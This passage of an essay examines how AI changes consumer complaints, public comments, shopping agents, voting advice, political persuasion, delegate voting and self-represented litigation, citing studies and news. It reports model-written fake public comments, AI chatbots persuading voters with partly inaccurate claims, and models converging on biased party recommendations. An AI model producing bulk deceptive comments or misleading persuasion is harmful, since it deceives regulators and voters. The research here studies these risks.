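AI also seems to help complaints succeed. Shin and Kim (2023), in *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, found that complaints that appeared to be written with AI were more likely to win relief, meaning money or some other remedy. But the people who used AI might have had stronger cases. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether people use AI but must have no other connection with their chance of success for the method to work. Across 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that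 using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). People who used AI tended to be those whose complaints were less likely to succeed to begin with.

So far this looks like an improvement in voice, since companies may previously have turned down good cases because the letters were bad. But it could also mean that companies now pay people for writing well. If AI helps by making real overcharges clear, the benefit should last when everybody uses it, but if it helps by making letters more eloquent, the advantage would disappear.

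The data from Shin and colleagues end just as complaints began to multiply. The CFPB (2026) received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Payments to complainants rose by only 12 per cent in 2025, from $93.5 million to about $105 million, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The average payment per complaint therefore fell from about $29 to about $16.

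This may have causes other than the one in the example of the 630 complaints. Former CFPB staff told WTOP that companies may be betting that the agency, which the Trump administration has weakened, won't pursue them. Also, most complaints are about credit reports, where people usually want a correction rather than money. The NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, says credit report complaints make up 85 per cent of the total and that companies reported giving relief to more than 2 million of the people who made them.

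AI is not the obvious cause of the increase either. A fraud consultant's analysis, Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), found that 59.3 per cent of the complaint narratives published in 2025 matched another one word for word, up from 3.2 per cent in 2015. "Credit washers" dispute genuine debts to try to get them removed from their records, and they only need to copy a template to do so. A language model would have worded each complaint differently, making the copying much harder to find.

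The response to the flood of complaints may damage voice more than the flood itself. Frank on Fraud reports that the CFPB plans to stop publishing complaint narratives, on the ground that they give only the consumer's side. Researchers, journalists and other customers would then lose a way to see what people are complaining about, even when someone spent an hour writing the complaint.

### Letters to legislators and comments on rules

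Politicians also judge letters partly by how much effort went into them. Congressional staff have long said in surveys that individually written emails influence an undecided member more than identical ones do.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written emails could pass for that kind of effort. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators were less likely to reply to the AI's emails, but by less than 2 percentage points. A reply is only weak evidence that a letter influenced anyone, since many offices answer everything they can. But the experiment shows that legislators' offices could not reliably screen out machine-written letters even in 2020, and models have become much better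 since.

Regulators have a similar problem when they invite the public to comment on proposed rules. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 comments written by a language model to a federal website about a change to Idaho's health insurance programme for poor people. They made up more than half of the comments received, and volunteers did no better than chance at identifying them. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

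People had done this without AI, as they had with the copied complaints. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of American net neutrality rules were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed.

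In 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules meant to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that uses AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. The case is hard to judge because nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote, and many of the senders may have agreed with the comments, as people do when they sign a petition.

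American regulators are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count the comments, so 20,000 copies of one argument should carry no more weight than one. If regulators stuck to this, mass-produced comments would mainly add to their reading, and software can group the duplicates. Officials who want to know how many people care, and how much, need evidence that an agent can't produce in bulk. They could survey a random sample of residents, or check identities so that each person counts once. A random survey also reaches people who would never have commented.

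### When nobody reads the complaint

Companies that receive more complaints than their staff can read will want AI to answer them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how well AI systems decide what complainants should get. Priest had AI models rewrite complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, each in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, classes and locations, and instructed the models to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

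For all three, changing a relevant fact, such as adding a documented error by the bank, had at least 49 times the effect of changing the style. All three treated complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or wealthier people slightly more generously. But the differences in how often groups got money were at most half a percentage point in the main test, and a human complaints department might well show larger ones.

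Individual decisions were less reassuring, because two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but the disagreement persisted among those that passed a check for such changes. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision nearly removed the education and class differences for one system, but did not make individual decisions more consistent. People with agents could exploit this inconsistency by sending the same complaint in ten wordings and keeping the best offer.

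A fair decision about one complaint also doesn't fix whatever caused it. Suppose a bank's software charges a fee twice, and an AI system correctly refunds each customer who writes in. Customers who don't notice the second charge keep paying it. A clerk who handled the same complaint twenty times in a week might have asked someone to fix the software. The bank could get the same result from AI, and probably a better one, by having it read all the complaints together and report repeated faults to a manager who has to act on them. Whether the bank does this depends on what the refunds cost, because if few people complain, refunding them may be cheaper than no longer overcharging everyone.

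Customers can also leave when nobody listens. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. This was an ordinary correction, and it depended on Klarna's fear of losing customers.

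### Agents that switch and cancel

People are slow to leave. In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney found that cancellations jump when a bank replaces a customer's payment card and subscription services have to ask for the new details. This suggests that many people had been paying for something they no longer wanted. The economists estimate that this inattention raises sellers' revenue by 14 per cent to more than 200 per cent, depending on the service.

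Some sellers add to the delay by making it harder to leave. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A company with customers who are slow to leave can let its service decline for years before its income falls.

An AI agent that checks every subscription each month would make exit a much better signal. Simpler services have already done part of this. British companies such as Flipper and Look After My Bills automatically moved households to cheaper gas and electricity tariffs, until the energy crisis of 2021 left hardly any cheaper tariffs. Customers who stayed on expensive tariffs had been paying for the bargains that attracted those who switched, so the bargains would have shrunk if everyone had used such a service.

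Agents could also fix the weakness Hirschman saw in exit, which is that the company doesn't learn why the customer left. When an agent cancels a broadband contract, it can report that the connection failed on eleven evenings in May. The company has more reason to believe this than an ordinary complaint, because the customer has left. But an agent can report only the faults it detects or hears about. This would not help the sellers in Project Deal, who did not notice that a weaker agent had cost them money.

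### Shops that keep agents out

An AI agent can't compare shops that block it. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a new Meta assistant that shops for people, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it. Other companies have chosen policies in between. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When someone picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket.

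Amazon says it blocked Muse partly for security reasons, because Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but this complaint is at least as much about Amazon's commercial interests as about shoppers. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it for places in search results that may not influence an agent, and it is building its own shopping agent.

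A federal appeals court has so far refused to let Amazon treat outside AI agents as hackers. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops from customers' Amazon accounts, and won an order to keep it out. The appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. The judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one using Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also thought the order "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 10 September the court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity.

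The ruling concerned only two computer-hacking laws, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that the popup shown to Muse's users also relied on Amazon's terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, worries that relying on contract law leaves ordinary users exposed, since they would be the ones breaking the contract.

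In November Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed Amazon among the sites that block agents. Customers can leave Amazon, and those who insist on using Muse now have a reason to. But an agent that can't read Amazon's prices can't alert a loyal Amazon customer when she is overpaying. For now the loss may fall mostly on her, since 59.7 per cent of recent purchases made with AI's help still ended on Amazon's website, according to PYMNTS. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, customers would rely on the shop's software to alert them when to go elsewhere.

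### When everyone leaves at once

Customers with good agents could also be too alert. Suppose a broadband company has a million customers and a faulty update makes its connections unreliable. If 3 per cent leave in the first month, managers lose 30,000 customers and have a strong reason to find the fault, while the other 970,000 keep paying and so fund the repair. If 600,000 households have agents that track reliability and switch provider the same afternoon, the company may go bankrupt before its engineers find the fault. Its rivals might also struggle to connect so many new customers, and they would face less competition if the company failed.

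Agents built on the same model are more likely than people to abandon a company together, just as Mori and Johnson's agents tended to rush for the same resource together. No large group of agents has done this yet. Agents still account for very little shopping, although the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in their traffic over 45 days (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*).

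Banks show how harmful fast exit could be, since a bank can fail simply because its customers leave. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. Those depositors were mostly companies whose managers talked to one another and had banking apps. The withdrawals correctly signalled that the bank had made mistakes, but they came too fast for anyone to act on the signal.

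Deposit insurance removes most households' reason to join a bank run, and their agents could take that into account. Ordinary companies have no such protection, but agents could restore some of Hirschman's cushion, the time a company has to recover because some customers are slow to leave. They could wait a random number of weeks before switching companies because of a fault that might be temporary. Each household would do slightly better if its own agent left at once while the others waited, so a developer might lose customers if only its agents waited.

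## Do elections still correct governments when AI advises or stands in for voters?

Customers can leave a company at any time, but voters have to wait for an election to dismiss a government. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this power to dismiss was the main point of elections. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that we should ask how a country can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, because any answer to the second question will sometimes put incompetent or cruel people in charge. In his view, voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can recognise failure and the people responsible then leave office.

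### How well do voters recognise failure?

In *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that voters keep a rough running tally of how life has gone under each party. Even someone who has never read a manifesto can do this, because she knows whether she lost her job or can afford her rent.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that election results reflect many things no government controls. Sharks killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about 3 percentage points that autumn. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Even where governments have some influence, as with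 incomes, voters respond mostly to the last few months before an election.

The shark result is doubtful, because Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) looked at fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. Other critics argue that voters may be right to react to a flood, since it can show whether the government maintained the levees.

But voters don't seem to reward maintenance. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that responds to these votes will neglect levees and spend generously on clean-up. An AI adviser could help by telling a flooded homeowner whether officials had ignored warnings. She would still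 rely on her own experience to know what the flood had done to her, but the adviser's information could help her blame the right people.

### When everybody asks the same adviser

Condorcet's theorem, which explains how many mediocre judges can form a reliable majority, requires them to judge independently. Their mistakes then mostly cancel out. If 1,001 voters choose between two options and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

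*P* = Σ C(1001, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 501 to 1001

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them from 1,001. If the voters judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If all 1,001 follow one adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time, they are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time.

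| Who decides | Chance that the majority is right, % |
|---|---|
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 99.9 |
| 100 follow an adviser who is right 55% of the time, 901 decide independently | 72 |
| All follow an adviser who is right 55% of the time | 55 |
| 100 follow an adviser who is right 95% of the time, 901 decide independently | 97 |
| All follow an adviser who is right 95% of the time | 95 |

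Most of the loss in accuracy occurs even if only a tenth of the voters follow the adviser. When the adviser is wrong, the 901 independent voters cast about 496 votes on average for the right option, which needs 501 to win.

A voter who follows an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time makes far fewer mistakes. But if everyone follows the same adviser, the electorate goes from choosing wrongly less than once in a thousand elections to once in twenty. The lower error rate assumes that voters judge independently, and real voters already share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so their majority is nowhere near 99.9 per cent reliable. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, following the adviser would be a large improvement. The theorem also applies only where voters want the same thing and disagree about how to get it.

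A better objection to the excellent adviser is that even such an adviser may repeat a mistake. An adviser who misjudges a housing policy this year may misjudge it again in four years, and may explain away the rising rents in between. Independent voters who pay those rents have a reason to reconsider. diZerega quotes a supporting argument from Hayek (1960), who accepted that an elite might govern better at any given moment but thought that democracy proves its value over time.

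### Advice on whom to vote for

Some people already ask AI how to vote. In a Dutch survey, 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over (University of Amsterdam, 2025). *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some voters asked AI to research their ballots and even to decide for them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

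Asking a second chatbot may not reveal the first one's mistake. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models from three companies 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election. Most profiles included a view on one issue. When the invented voter opposed amending the constitution, a model was between 37 and 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party. Two other parties held equally left-wing positions on the issue, but all five models converged on the Communists. Four more powerful models tested in March showed the same pattern.

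The likely cause is that the Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to everyone, while the main Japanese news organisations block AI systems. The models also often treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Miyazaki and Hall base this explanation partly on the sources the models cited, and one model hardly ever cited any, so it is plausible but not certain. If it is right, competition among AI companies won't make their advice independent as long as their models draw on the same pages.

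The Dutch data protection authority found a similar narrowing in 2025. It gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, and 56 per cent of the recommendations went to two parties (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). The chatbots almost never recommended some smaller parties, even for profiles that matched those parties' views.

A German study is more encouraging. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election. The model saw their positions on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much they cared about each. The researchers then measured how well a party matched a voter:

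Match = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|)

On each issue, *x* is the voter's position and *z* the party's, both from 1 to 11, and *w* is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. Leaving climate change aside, suppose a voter is at 10 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 3 on taxes, with an importance of 1. A party at 9 on immigration and 8 on taxes scores −10, while a party at 6 on immigration and 3 on taxes scores −20. The first party is the better match, even though the second agrees with her completely on taxes.

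The party Gemini recommended would have been a better match than the one the person had voted for in just over half of cases, and a worse match in about 12 per cent. In the rest, the match would have been the same, mostly because Gemini picked the party the person had voted for. The gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Conventional voting-advice websites mainly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot might reach the voters who need more help.

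Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of voters. The formula recommended it to about 20 per cent, and 15 per cent had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the formula. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why Gemini's recommendations differed from the formula's. A conventional advice website publishes its method, so a party that suspects bias can check it.

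Matching also leaves out the running tally that Fiorina described. German voters voted the Free Democrats out of parliament in 2025, after their coalition collapsed. Gemini recommended the party more often than people had voted for it, because it matched on policy positions and had no information about which parties these voters blamed. Such advice could help people find a party that agrees with them but also make it easier for a failed government to survive. Voters can avoid this if they think to ask about the government's record as well.

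### Can chatbots talk voters round?

A campaign can also use chatbots to argue its case. Hause Lin and colleagues had an AI model argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans about the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, though changing how people rate a candidate is easier than changing how they vote.

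People are easier to persuade about policies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point. The most effective instruction to the models was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, and each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

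Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Models that produce more claims just seem to make more mistakes.

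Accuracy may have improved since then. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) rated 95.7 per cent of 12,681 claims as accurate, but it used a different test.

People are poor at detecting the mistakes that remain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people thought the persuader had made things up. In the same experiments, AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had spent about eight hours preparing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', so the volume of claims probably explains most of it.

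When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little influence on an autumn election, but an assistant that someone talks to every day could renew the effect.

It is also unclear how many changed opinions become changed votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but found no correlation between its effects on people's opinions and its effects on their actions. Participants in these studies were also paid to have the conversation, while real voters can end it whenever they like.

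Knowing that AI wrote a message does little to protect people from being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages labelled as AI-written and messages labelled as human-written, even though nearly everyone believed the labels. Knowing about a chatbot's intent or bias helps more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when they learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found the same when people thought the chatbot was biased.

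If rival parties all have good chatbots, much of the chatbots' influence may cancel out, as it does with advertising. But the company that supplies them could still decide which positions they argue for. The result would be the same kind of shared error as the Japanese models' preference for one party, except that it would be deliberate.

### Delegates that vote for people

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software delegate that learns her views and votes on every bill. When citizens elect representatives, someone who likes a party's tax policy has to accept its views on prisons too. A delegate could follow her views on each issue separately, and it could read a thousand bills a year, which almost no citizen would do.

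Delegates of this kind can already predict people's answers fairly well. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' opinions about proposals from the two main presidential candidates of 2022. The models predicted a person's other opinions better than the assumption that she agreed with everything her side proposed.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then built a model of each person from the transcript. The models matched about 69 per cent of people's answers to a long-running social survey. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the models were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

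Random errors by AI representatives may hardly affect the result of a vote because they can cancel out, but errors that all the representatives shared would not. *Generative AI voting* used AI representatives to re-create American presidential elections and a Swiss city's vote on which local projects to fund. The representatives were less consistent on complicated ballots, but the city's overall results held up well under a counting method designed to give every group of voters a fair share of the budget. The models in that study are old, and newer ones should represent people better.

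The 81 per cent figure also means that people gave a different answer about a fifth of the time after only two weeks. Some had probably ticked a box carelessly, but others may have changed their minds, and a delegate trained on the first interview can't distinguish the two, however good the model.

People can change their minds a great deal when they talk to one another. In 2019 James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought about 500 American voters together for a weekend of discussion. Beforehand, 79 per cent of the Republicans wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come legally. Afterwards, 40 per cent did. AI delegates built the week before would have cast the wrong vote for roughly four in ten of these Republicans. The delegates could hold a discussion among themselves, but nobody has shown that their positions would change when those of the voters they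 represent would.

A delegate can't take account of its principal's eight-hour wait in a hospital corridor unless she mentions it or the delegate has access to her records, just as the shopping agent can't take account of unwanted rice it isn't told about. Someone who has handed politics over to software might complain to her family but not think to tell the delegate. The government would then win her vote based on opinions she held before she fell ill.

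AI delegates seem most useful where people would otherwise not vote, such as in a local vote on cycle lanes that 5 per cent of residents would otherwise decide. They are least suitable for deciding whether to keep a government, because voters' recent experience matters most in that decision and people need to make it only every few years.

### Do states listen because they need their citizens?

An election can't correct a government that ignores the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have heeded their citizens mainly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Rulers extended schooling and the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which gives a president who has lost an election a strong reason to leave office. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing,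 elections might continue while governments had less and less reason to respect the results.

Oil-funded states offer a partial test, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. He found some evidence that their governments bought support with low taxes and generous spending, and that they spent more on repression.

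Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no such effect, and in some tests oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised it. This fits the theory, because oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing date after seeing that the longer record showed no effect, so their result is less convincing than if they had predicted it.

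Oil can help democracy in some places, according to Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008). Where a few people own most of the wealth, they may oppose elections because they fear that poor voters will tax them. If oil pays for schools and hospitals, they have less to fear. Profits from AI might have the same effect if the state collected them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most of the harm in these studies comes from autocrats who stay in power longer, so the findings give citizens of a democracy some reassurance, but only a little.

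A field experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga tested one step of the argument more directly. The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Jonathan Weigel (2020) found that residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely than residents of other neighbourhoods to attend a public meeting or submit an assessment of the government. So taxation seems to make people demand more from the state, although the experiment doesn't show that the state gave them more.

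This research supports a weaker version of the claim by Kulveit and colleagues. Independence from taxpayers probably helps rulers who are already unaccountable, but there is little sign that it destroys an established democracy. Oil revenue frees a state from its taxpayers, but not from its workers or soldiers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but he fell within months, after oil workers went on strike and the army finally declared itself neutral. AI could replace both the workers and the soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without them, so the oil studies can't show how such a state would treat its voters.

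## What do litigants contribute to the law, and what changes when AI drafts and decides cases?

A citizen who has lost an election can still go to court, where she doesn't need majority support. One person with a good case can change a rule for a whole country. But judges can't start cases, so a bad rule made by judges usually survives until someone sues over it and refuses to settle.

### How a dispute becomes a rule

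In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café near Glasgow and, she said, found the remains of a snail in the bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract to sue under. Her solicitor had just lost a similar case about a dead mouse, but he sued the manufacturer anyway. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that manufacturers must take reasonable care not to injure the people who use their products. Nobody proved there had been a snail, because the parties settled before a trial of the facts.

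The ruling became a precedent because lower courts must follow the reasons a higher court gives for its decisions. A trial court's ruling usually binds only the two sides, so a new precedent normally needs someone who will also pay for an appeal.

Few disputes get near that point. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and some other disputes online, closed 50,332 disputes between July 2016 and March 2026. The parties settled or withdrew 45 per cent of them, and 23 per cent ended in a default decision, which usually means the other side never responded. A tribunal member decided only 24 per cent.

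One of those was Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada over its chatbot. He turned down the airline's offer of a $200 coupon and sued. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers in many countries have discussed it since. If Moffatt had told an AI agent to get him some money with as little trouble as possible, it might well have taken the coupon.

Companies that face many similar claims can exploit this. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that an insurer, for instance, can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. The company may then offer a claimant with a strong case more than her claim is worth, and she will refuse only if she wants something besides money.

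Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued in 1977 that wasteful rules cost people more, so people fight over them in court more often and judges get more chances to overturn them. On this theory, litigants select which rules judges reconsider, even if the judges can't tell which rules are wasteful.

### Why cheaper lawsuits can mean more trials

Suppose a builder sues a customer for $100,000. The builder thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while the customer thinks his chance is 40 per cent. A trial would cost each of them $20,000. The builder expects to get $70,000 minus his costs, so he will accept any offer above $50,000. The customer expects to lose $40,000 plus her costs, so she will pay anything up to $60,000. They settle somewhere in between.

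They go to trial only if

(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the claimant's estimate of his chance of winning, *q* the defendant's estimate of that same chance, *S* the amount at stake and *C* the two sides' costs added together. Here the left side is $30,000 and the right side $40,000.

AI can change both sides of this condition. If it drafts the documents and cuts each party's costs to $5,000, the same disagreement leads to a trial. If AI also predicts the outcome, and the parties' estimates move to 55 and 50 per cent, they settle again.

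| Situation | Least the builder accepts | Most the customer pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50,000 | $60,000 | Settlement |
| AI drafts the documents | $65,000 | $45,000 | Trial |
| AI drafts and predicts the outcome | $50,000 | $55,000 | Settlement |

The condition assumes that each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States, and that both care only about the money in this case. An insurer that fears a precedent has more at stake than the claimant, so it may settle when the formula predicts a trial.

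AI may not bring the two sides' predictions of a case's outcome closer together. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people read the same case file and bargain over a settlement. Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file failed to settle 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for pairs who learned afterwards. A neutral forecast that both sides trust might correct this bias, but the gap could widen if each side asks an assistant that tends to agree with its user.

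### More people suing without a lawyer

Easier drafting also affects who sues. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model someone who can hire a lawyer, sue without one or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $20,000 and gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning. Without a lawyer, her chance is 10 per cent, and drafting the documents takes effort she would pay $3,000 to avoid.

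She drops any claim worth less than $3,000 / 0.1, or $30,000, because a tenth of it wouldn't cover the cost of her effort. She hires a lawyer if the claim is worth more than ($20,000 − $3,000) / (0.5 − 0.1), or $42,500. Between those amounts, she represents herself. If AI reduces the cost of her effort to $600, the range for representing herself becomes $6,000 to $48,500. Some people who would have hired a lawyer now represent themselves, but with these figures the range widens mostly at the lower end, among people who would have dropped their claims.

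American federal courts show roughly this pattern. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that for nearly two decades, people without lawyers were involved in about 11 per cent of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share rose to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer roughly doubled, to about 39,000, while cases in which only the defendant had none became slightly less common. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline overall.

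The increase in self-representation was concentrated in subjects such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and there was almost no increase in subjects such as patents. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 districts and found that self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. Most prisoners can't use chatbots, so this is evidence that AI caused the increase, though other changes may have affected only one of the groups.

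Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 of 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, and probably had too few written by people without lawyers.

There are fewer figures for England. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has said AI can turn a tenant's "lengthy ramblings" about a landlord into an intelligible claim within minutes. He suggested this may explain a recent rise in county court claims, according to Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes*.

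### Do the new claims succeed?

Lawsuits written with AI look more professional but seem to do no better in court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in complaints by people without lawyers, such as sentences of unusually similar length. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones cited 6.0 legal sources per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs in flagged cases were no more likely to win.

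The flag is a rough guide to who used AI, because some people write in even sentences without help. The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case, because American lawyers who are paid only if they win turn down weak cases, and that incentive doesn't apply to a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI may have helped people draft documents without improving their access to justice.

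That may be too pessimistic. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed as filings grew. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many of the people who settled presumably received something, and some would never have sued without AI. But poverty doesn't seem to explain who benefits, because the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent.

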